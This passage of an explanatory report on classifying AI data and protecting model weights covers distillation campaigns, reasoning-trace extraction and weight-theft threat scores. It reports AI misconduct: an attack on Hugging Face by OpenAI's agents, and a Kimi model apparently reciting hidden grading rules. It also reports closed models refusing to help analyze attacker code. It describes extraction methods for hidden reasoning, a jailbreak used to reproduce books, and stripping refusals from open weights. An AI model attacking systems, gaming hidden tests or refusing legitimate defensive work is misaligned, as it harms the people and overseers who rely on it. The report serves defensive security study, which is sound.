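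Another objection is that access controls could slow the response to a pandemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak, but somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on about 10 January 2020, and the World Health Organization did not declare an international emergency until 30 January. The exemption also would not cover data from older work on related viruses, which vaccine designers needed immediately. They could still have applied for that data, so the harm would depend on how quickly a committee answered.

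The proposal has no legal force. It calls for the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, and to bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the United States has no overarching biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond its program for certain listed agents and toxins. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the Trump administration's push to build AI systems on huge scientific datasets.

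Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an endorsement of data controls in general, made at a conference, which is weaker support for these five levels.

### Whether a model inherits the tier of its training data

Under the NSA's rule, an output takes the classification of its input. Whether model weights should take the classification of their training data depends partly on how much of that data someone could extract from the weights.

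Models memorize some passages of their training data and can repeat them almost word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak and then reproduced 95.8%, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%.

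A famous novel is an extreme case because the web contains so many copies and quotations of it. Models are much less likely to memorize text that appears once, so these percentages don't mean that anyone could recover most of a hospital's records from a model trained on them. The attackers worked through a commercial service, which could refuse requests or close accounts, whereas a thief with the weights could try as many prompts as they liked and read the exact probability of each next word.

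A developer can limit memorization by removing duplicates, or by training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, an observer can hardly tell from the model whether a particular record was in the data. The noise usually makes the model less accurate.

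A guarantee about single records protects a patient's record, but it doesn't contain the danger in BDL-4 biological data. That danger is the general pattern across many experiments, which the model is supposed to learn. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid researchers to export the weights of any model trained on high-hazard data. In effect, the model gets the same tier as its training data, even if nobody can extract any of that data from it.

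Whether a model inherits the tier of its training data should depend on why the data was sensitive. A model trained on hazardous data should keep the data's tier unless tests show that it lacks the dangerous abilities the data could teach. Before lowering the tier of a model trained on private records, the developer can measure how much of that data an attacker who has the weights could extract. Neither rule addresses poisoned text, because the danger passes to the model even if the data had a low secrecy rating.

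### What users send to a model

A company can classify its training data before using it, but prompts arrive unclassified. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes an engineer who was building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company and thought he or she was using Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The engineer's prompts contained internal code and working login credentials from several major companies. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had secretly forwarded the prompts to Claude. Another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, relayed requests that exposed credentials for a Russian government database.

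The users in these cases had misjudged who would receive their text, and the company that received it could not control what they sent. A developer therefore has to set its default tier for the most sensitive prompts it can reasonably expect. It can also scan for passwords and remove them before logging anything.

When a model looks things up in a customer's files, the retrieved documents already have owners and access rules. The software should check the user's permissions at every search, because a model that can read the whole archive will otherwise quote payroll records to employees who aren't allowed to see them. Embeddings of those documents are lists of numbers, but they need the same tier as the text because researchers have reconstructed short passages from them almost exactly. If a customer deletes a document but its embedding remains, the deletion is incomplete.

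Developers that serve many customers can put all the customers' embeddings in one database and filter each search by customer. This is cheap, but a single missing filter can show one company's contracts to another. Giving each customer a separate database and encryption key costs more but limits the damage from such a mistake. Temporary stores need the same separation, including the caches that hold a model's computations on a long prompt for reuse.

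### Why outputs are sensitive in bulk

A single chatbot answer is rarely secret, since the developer has just given it to a member of the public, but several million answers can be used to train a competing model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation becomes a security problem when outsiders do it covertly and against the terms of service.

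Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic said it had since disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers, and gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Disclosure | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
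| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
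| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* covers a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. It counts exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, so it overlaps with the September total for Alibaba.

All these numbers come from the company that says it was the victim, and they count traffic rather than training examples. Moonshot used Claude to answer some of its customers and saved at least some of those exchanges. Most of Zhipu's requests asked Claude to clean up text that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering. The amount of text used to train rival models could therefore be well below the totals.

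In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published in September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. CISA is the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The advisory supports Anthropic's general account, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

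Distillation is hard to spot in any one account. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, which a busy programming team could produce with automated tools. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

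As with other aggregated data, the developer has to protect the collection as a whole and limit how fast any group of related accounts can build it up. Proxy services make this difficult by mixing distillation with requests from ordinary customers. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that American companies can win the fight against distillation. Some transcripts also leave through legitimate customers. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. Labeling the conversations in Anthropic's own systems could not have prevented that sale.

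The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers share intelligence with each other and monitor accounts for unusual use. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so the data is less useful. This could hurt innocent people, because a hospital or engineering firm wrongly flagged as a distiller would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A developer that cares about the integrity of its outputs would do better to block a suspicious account openly.

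How much harm distillation does is also uncertain. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a model improved significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic gives no measurements for these results, and it has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. Training on another model's outputs clearly does transfer ability, since developers rely on it for their own small models.

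### Reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are the most valuable outputs, because another model can learn from them how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. They can also repeat confidential details from the prompt. Both are good reasons to put traces in a higher tier than finished answers.

Anthropic withholds Claude's raw reasoning traces and returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's software find the trace later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full text. A reference needs the same protection as the trace if anyone who holds it can use it to recover the trace.

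Other attackers asked Claude for its reasoning. One company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract it. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Another told Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into various languages. Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning. On newer models, Anthropic also stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to trick the model into revealing its reasoning.

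These defences disadvantage honest users. A customer who wants to know why a model reached a bad decision gets a summary of the trace and has to trust that it matches the original. The developer's staff who look for misuse may need the full traces, so the developer can't solve the problem by deleting them immediately.

### Keeping logs and deleting them

Developers have good reason to delete logs quickly to protect privacy. A deleted conversation can't leak, and under European law companies should keep personal data no longer than they need it. Some developers offer business customers contracts under which they store no prompts or outputs.

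Security teams want data kept for longer, since they often recognise an attack only after it has run for weeks. Anthropic's letter about Alibaba covers a period of 44 days. A company that deletes everything after 30 days would lose the first two weeks of a campaign that long before it ended. Anthropic could describe the Chinese engineer's credentials only because somebody could examine the requests. Courts can also require companies to keep data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve, as evidence in a copyright case, ChatGPT logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased.

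Part of the conflict disappears when the developer separates content from metadata (the record of who sent a request, when, from where and how they paid), because some checks on users don't require the text of their prompts. In February Anthropic attributed the campaigns mainly through internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. The American agencies similarly tell developers to compare usage with the type of subscription and to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum.

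Metadata can't reveal all misuse. Someone asking how to make a pathogen more contagious may send only a few messages, at a normal hour, from a paid account. To catch that, a classifier has to read the text as it arrives, and an investigator needs the conversation if the classifier flags it. Keeping flagged conversations longer than the rest is reasonable, although some will have been flagged by mistake and belong to innocent users.

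Fernhill could divide its inference data like this (the periods are only an illustration):

| Material | Tier | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary conversation | Confidential | Classifiers; staff with an approved reason | 30 days |
| The whole store of conversations | Restricted | Nobody in bulk without special approval | Rolling 30 days |
| Flagged conversations | Restricted | Named investigators | Up to two years |
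| Retrieved documents | The customer's own label | The customer's authorized users | Until the answer is complete |
| Embeddings of customers' files | Same as the files | The customer's search system | Until the customer deletes the file |
| Raw reasoning traces | Restricted | Named investigators and researchers | 30 days |
| Request metadata | Confidential | Fraud and security staff | One year |

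Fernhill's privacy officer reasonably objected to keeping metadata for a year. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, so the same kind of metadata could identify a journalist or a patient who thought deleting a chat had removed it. Fernhill now replaces account names with codes after 90 days and keeps the list matching codes to names in a separate restricted file. Investigators can still see that hundreds of accounts acted together, but they need approval to find out who owned them.

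Fernhill has to reclassify any of this material that it wants to train on. The 30-day limit has little effect once a conversation is in a training set, and even less if the next model memorizes it. Fernhill therefore uses only conversations whose owners have agreed, and strips out names and credentials. It then sends the result through the same staging area as text from the web, because an attacker can plant poisoned data in a chat as easily as on a web page.

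## Why model weights go in the top tier

None of the published guidance assigns frontier model weights to a tier, so a developer that puts them in its top tier has to supply the reasons. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Weights pack the results of costly data, computing and research into something a thief can copy.
2. The thief can run the model without repeating the training.
3. Safeguards outside the model do not come with the copy, and the thief can train away those inside it.
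4. The developer cannot undo the theft.
5. Strict controls can make the theft much harder while the developer goes on using the model.

A model's weights belong in the top tier if the model could also do severe harm in the wrong hands, but many models couldn't.

### What a thief gains

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study behind the five security levels, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the study's lead author, adds that a thief also avoids spending on talent and infrastructure, which such figures leave out.

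The cost of a final training run can leave out a large part of what a developer spent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later study of research know-how, gives the example of DeepSeek. The company reported $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, not counting earlier research and experiments. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

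Running a finished model costs little compared with training it. RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its layers and connections are arranged), but RAND thinks someone might infer it from the structure of the weights.

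Running a model is cheap per answer, but the machines are expensive. Moonshot has published the weights of its model Kimi K3, yet few people can run it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, it needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and one recommended set-up has 64 or more processors. A hobbyist with a stolen model of that size could do little with it at home. A state could run it easily, and a criminal group might rent the hardware.

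### What happens to the safeguards

Some of a commercial model's safeguards run on the developer's computers. Classifiers scan prompts and answers, and staff investigate suspicious accounts and close them. These safeguards don't apply to a copy running somewhere else.

The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because someone who stole a model's weights could alter them in the same way. The founder of a security company told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without its refusals (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 results for the usual name for such versions. Many of these are probably variants of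 the same few models, so the number is a better indication of how common the practice is than of how many different models people have altered.

Adding knowledge that a model never learned is harder, but a thief who has the missing data can fine-tune the model on it, as researchers did with Evo 2.

### Why nobody can undo it

A company cannot make a thief delete stolen weights, whereas it can change a stolen password or retrain a poisoned model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the publication of open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Stolen weights pose the same risk once the thief has shared them.

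A spy agency would more likely keep its copy secret. That limits the harm, because only one more organisation has the model, but the developer can't check who else has received it and may not even know about the theft. RAND warns that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, so a developer can't rely on responding after a theft.

### Why strict controls can work

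RAND also concentrated on weights because they are easier to protect than the other ingredients of a model. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and training data often comes from public sources. Frontier weights are far too large to memorize. Most users need a model's answers rather than the file itself, so the developer can give them an interface that returns answers but makes copying the weights difficult.

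Protecting model weights is still difficult, and some of the best tools don't exist yet. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders to rank what the field should work on. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected processor, ranked fourth for importance. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, and engineers still have to design it. Three of the study's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, although neither project would obviously benefit it.

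### How RAND assessed the threat

RAND's study introduced the framework that Google and the SL5 Task Force have since built on. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and searched published reports for real attacks. They listed 38 ways an attacker could reach the weights, grouped into nine categories. They included a method if there was evidence of its real use, if several experts told them of unpublicised cases, or if most of the experts who commented on it agreed that it was new but likely.

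The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each of RAND's five kinds of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives the score of the most feasible route in each category.

| Category | Amateurs (OC1) | Professionals (OC2) | Crime groups, insiders (OC3) | States, standard operations (OC4) | States, top priority (OC5) |
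|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access controls | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
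| Human intelligence (such as bribery) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 38 routes, amateurs score 4 or more on none, opportunistic professionals on two, crime groups and insiders on 13, and the most capable states on 29. The biggest relative jump therefore comes with crime groups and insiders, well before the level of state attackers.

RAND assumed an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as a success if it took the thief one useful step closer to the weights. These scores therefore don't give the chance that a frontier developer will lose its weights. Frontier developers should be harder targets. In May 2025 Thiergart (2025), a leader of the SL5 Task Force, informally estimated in *Security* that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The scores are also rough averages of opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes,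 and they disagreed most about what states can do.

RAND thought its estimates might be too low, since states' most advanced operations rarely become public. AI is another reason they might be too low. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, but a professional hacker with such a model may now be able to do things that RAND's experts expected only from a larger group.

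RAND used the scores to build its security levels. It placed each defence in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route the defence protects against, then made adjustments after further discussion. The levels therefore depend on estimates from 2024, and somebody should repeat the exercise.

### If open models are only months behind

Critics can reasonably ask why a developer should spend heavily to protect weights that will lose most of their value within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by taking each open model's score on a general index of ability and finding the day a closed model on public sale first reached it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the gap had grown to 93 days.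 The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. For cyberattack skills, AISI found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open model six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of these skills.

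All these gaps exist while developers are guarding their weights. If developers stopped and thieves published the stolen weights, the gaps would shrink to almost nothing, so their present size is a poor argument for relaxing security. The comparisons also leave out private models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with these models, and someone who stole one would gain more than three months.

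A few months also help if defenders use them well. When a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's makers need time to fix those flaws before everyone has a model that can find them. AISI warns that the shrinking gap leaves less time for these repairs.

Thiergart argues instead that security would matter even if China caught up completely. Two evenly matched rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage each other's models, especially once AI does much of the research and a delay of weeks could decide who leads. This is a good reason to protect the integrity of weights, but it doesn't show that they need to be secret.

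The objection does limit how long secrecy is worth paying for. On present figures, secrecy keeps a developer ahead of open models for two to seven months, depending on the ability. If open models came within a few weeks of the frontier on the most dangerous abilities, the most expensive controls would be hard to justify on secrecy grounds.

### Easier ways to get the same abilities

A rival might not need to steal the weights, because it can distill the model or steal the know-how behind it. With help from a workshop of 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 routes for stealing such algorithmic insights, in the same nine categories. Most also apply to weights, but six apply only to know-how, including drawing on what former employees remember. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, because these depend on a company's carelessness rather than the attacker's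 skill.

The study proposes five insight security levels (ISLs), matched to the same five kinds of attacker:

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test versions of models; monitoring of key computers |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal sensitivity labels; separate compartments for research; a programme against insider threats |
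| ISL4 | Networks cut off from the internet; shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Government-style vetting; no remote work; living quarters on site |

A stolen technique may be worth more than a stolen model to a rival with its own chips, data and engineers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The rival could use a technique that contributes to such gains in one model after another, whereas a stolen model soon becomes outdated.

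Most of the other people who might misuse a model don't have those things. A terrorist group could do nothing with a training recipe but might be able to run a finished model, so weights need protection even if some attackers could steal the recipe instead. Weights also reveal some of the techniques used to make them. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask developers to reach a suitable security level for their weights first and then add the measures for insights. They accept that the two levels may differ, for example SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

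Experts RAND interviewed in 2024 gave crime groups and ordinary state operations only a 20–40% chance of succeeding with distillation, and the top state operations 40–60%. The campaigns Anthropic has since described suggest that these estimates were too low, though RAND did say that this route could change quickly. The US Treasury Secretary has called distillation "IP theft", but The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on it.

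Someone who copies a model by distillation has to send a very large number of requests through a service that the developer controls and can monitor. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once and has no further contact with the developer. That difference justifies stricter rules for the weights, but not unlimited spending. If a developer has reached SL4 for its weights while its researchers discuss unpublished methods in cafés, it should probably spend its next million on protecting those methods.

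### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can slow the research that makes a model valuable. Thiergart, who wants much stronger security, says that dividing up information as American secret programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. In the study of insights, experts who called for strict measures and those who complained about the burden disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Neither group generally denied that the measures were needed or that they were burdensome.

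Restricting the publication of model weights also has drawbacks for outsiders. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a 2024 review of policy options by the US government agency NTIA, lists among them slower research on safety and bias and less insight into how advanced models work. It also lists a possible benefit, which is keeping dangerous abilities from hostile states and criminals.

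The argument became public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to American models at a much lower price and some US officials considered restricting Chinese open models. In a letter defending open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argued that a few closed models would create "single points of failure" and leave critical technology with a handful of providers. OpenAI and Google signed, although both keep their leading models closed. The order of events and the count of 77 signatory firms come from PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*.

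Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever called for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He doubted that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia, another signatory, sells the chips that open models run on.

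The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good example for the letter's supporters. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, leading closed models refused to help analyze the attackers' code because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, instead. If every capable model had been closed, Hugging Face would have had to persuade a supplier to make an exception during an emergency.

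That is a strong argument for publishing some capable models, but it isn't a reason for a developer to guard its unpublished weights less carefully. Theft gives power to the thief, who may be a foreign intelligence service, and the public gains nothing unless the thief publishes the model. Restricting weights also hinders research less than restricting know-how does, since most researchers can use a model through an interface without receiving the file. Researchers who study the numbers inside a model are an exception and need a protected place to work.

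Putting model weights in the top tier could still concentrate power, because a temporary decision to withhold them can become permanent. Once a company has built expensive defences around a model, nobody on the security team has a reason to suggest publishing it. Setting a fixed date to reconsider the label helps, particularly if someone outside that team has to justify keeping it.

### Which weights qualify

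RAND excludes weights that are not critical to secure, and suggests that developers could protect potentially risky models by default until they have assessed them. It also sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. The weights of such a model are no longer secret, but a company that runs it still has to stop anyone from altering its copy.

The main test is what a thief could do with the stolen model that they could not do with the best downloadable model. A rival's closed model doesn't count in this comparison, however good it is, because the rival's safeguards still apply to it.

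The comparison has to cover each dangerous ability separately. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 in the simulated network attack. A developer that looked only at the short tasks might have lowered the tier of Opus 4.6 too soon. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios, and in such a case it is safer to wait before lowering the tier.

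A model's age is a useful prompt for reviewing its tier but a bad basis for deciding the outcome. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, since February 2024, the best model on Epoch AI's index has kept first place for a median of about seven weeks. Open models were 93 days behind in December 2026. A developer that lowered a model's tier as soon as it lost first place would often do so while the model was still ahead of everything the public could download.

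A company may also put a harmless model in its top tier because that model earns most of the company's revenue. This is a legitimate business decision, but the company shouldn't describe it as a public safety measure, and each model added to the tier brings more staff into it.

### Three models

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, against 337 for the best open model. The gap shows that no open model is its equal overall, although a general score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Its developer should therefore presume that the weights belong in the top tier unless tests of dangerous abilities show otherwise. The same presumption should apply to compressed copies and late checkpoints. Several leading open models appeared two to six months after a closed model had reached their level, so it would be sensible to review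 the classification after two months and again whenever a strong open model comes out.

Suppose Fernhill still has a model from 2023 that is about as capable as GPT-4 was. Its training was expensive, nobody outside the company has ever had the weights, and a thief could remove its safeguards and keep the weights permanently. Almost every premise of the argument for the top tier holds, yet theft would do the public little harm because anyone can download something better. That level of ability has become ordinary. According to Mozilla's figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the price of running a model at that level has fallen from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, largely because of open models.

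Fernhill moves these weights from restricted to confidential. It doesn't make them public, because the model may have memorized private text and its design may reveal techniques Fernhill still uses. If customers still depend on the model, the weights also keep the "change-controlled" mark.

Fernhill screens each prompt to its main model with a much smaller classifier, which blocks requests for help with weapons. The classifier can't generate text, cost little to train, and runs on a single chip. Judged by its own abilities, it belongs in a low tier.

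Someone who stole the guard model could study its mistakes without Fernhill seeing the failed attempts, then use what they learned against the live service. If they could alter it, they could switch off the protection for every user at once. Its tier therefore has to reflect the harm the main model could do without it. Fernhill's engineers disagreed and proposed the confidential tier, arguing that a stolen guard model, unlike a stolen frontier model, can be replaced, and that the company has other safeguards behind it.

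Fernhill keeps the guard restricted and change-controlled while it is in service. This requires almost nothing extra, because the guard runs on the same protected servers as the main model, and the high-water mark already applies to them. The engineers' point matters more after the guard is replaced. Fernhill then lowers the old guard to confidential, but only if tests show that the new one doesn't make the same mistakes. The new guard may well make them if both were trained on the same examples.

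## When safety evaluation material belongs in the top tier

The main reason for guarding frontier weights is that a thief could run the model, which doesn't apply to evaluation material. Some evaluation material still belongs in the top tier, but most doesn't, and some is more useful if published.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone rescue a failed experiment with a virus. The method describes what the test covers and how the developer scores it. Experts write the questions, reference answers and a marking guide. Other staff write attack prompts to get the model past its safeguards. Grading code compares the model's answers with the reference answers. Running the test produces raw transcripts of everything the model wrote and scores broken down by question, subject or type of attack.

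A developer may restrict any of these parts because it contains dangerous knowledge, because the test works only while it is secret, or because it reveals weak points in the safeguards. Recording the reason is useful because some reasons last longer than others. An attack prompt loses most of its value to an attacker once the developer fixes the weakness, but dangerous laboratory instructions remain dangerous.

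### Questions and answers that teach something dangerous

An information hazard is information that could help someone cause harm. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also warns of attention hazards, which arise when a report alerts people to a danger they hadn't considered. It recommends that developers who report a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) publish one example but remove hazardous details such as the name of the virus.

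Reference answers are usually more hazardous than questions. A question about a failed laboratory step shows that the step is difficult, while the answer explains how to get it right. The marking guide for a long question can be even more hazardous, because it may list everything a workable plan has to contain.

Transcripts can be as dangerous as the answer key. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse requests, to find out the most the model can do. Its transcripts contain answers that the public version would withhold. Many will be wrong, but a thief who also has the grades can pick out the right ones.

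There is little evidence for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum based its advice on discussions with experts and gives no example of an attacker who learned something from an evaluation. Many questions in biology tests are about ordinary laboratory work that any student could look up. A developer should therefore ask a specialist to review each set of questions instead of restricting everything about biology. The reviewer has to consider the set as a whole, because 500 questions from published papers can together show which papers an expert considers important.

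### Tests that a model has already seen

A model that met a test's questions and answers in training may simply repeat them, a problem known as contamination.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured contamination in four openly available base models, which have had only their initial training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from a public benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model reproduced it in full, including the reference answer.

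Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original. It also reproduced 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of GPQA. The researchers then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked question wrong:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers to questions not found to have leaked ÷ all questions

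The table gives the results for ERNIE on three tests. Its last column follows from the others.

| Test | Leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Correct among questions not found to have leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86% |

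ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it hadn't recited. It may have been able to solve the leaked ones without having memorized them, or it may have memorized more than the researchers detected. Nobody can tell which from these scores, and that uncertainty is the main harm. Across 20 benchmarks, the adjustment moved ERNIE from first to last of the four models. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the model gets no credit for leaked questions it could have solved anyway.

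Rewording questions is another way to separate memory from ability. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, so that they referred to their subjects indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 percentage points overall, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Some of that fall may have occurred because the new wording was harder to follow.

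Xiao and Cheng (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They ranked 47 public models twice, once on original questions from four benchmarks and once on reworded versions. The rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If all models have memorized a test to a similar degree, their scores rise together and the order stays the same. The models were older, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result doesn't rule out a case like ERNIE, which had memorized far more than its rivals.

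A stable ranking is also of little use in safety testing, where a developer has to know whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. An inflated score can lead the developer to the wrong conclusion even if every competitor's score is inflated too.

Contamination can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. In a test of dangerous knowledge, memorized answers make the model look more capable than it is, so the developer takes precautions it may not need. After a few such false alarms, staff may dismiss a real warning. The error is more dangerous in a test of safeguards, because a model that has trained on the test's attack prompts will refuse them and look safe, although a slightly different prompt might still work.

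All three studies used general benchmarks, so the rate for safety tests is unknown. It may be lower, because fewer copies of those tests are online. It is still reasonable to expect the same problem in any safety test posted on the web.

### Keeping the grading secret from the tested model

A model can also learn how a test is graded. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier audit of Moonshot's Kimi models on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks for agents. While working, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent grading rules that weren't in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers separately asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for harmonizing a tune in the style of Bach, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading code checked. A model could guess some rules like this from musical convention, and the counts are small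 and come from an automatic judge. Still, the large difference between the two versions suggests that K3.1 Pro had seen some of the hidden tests.

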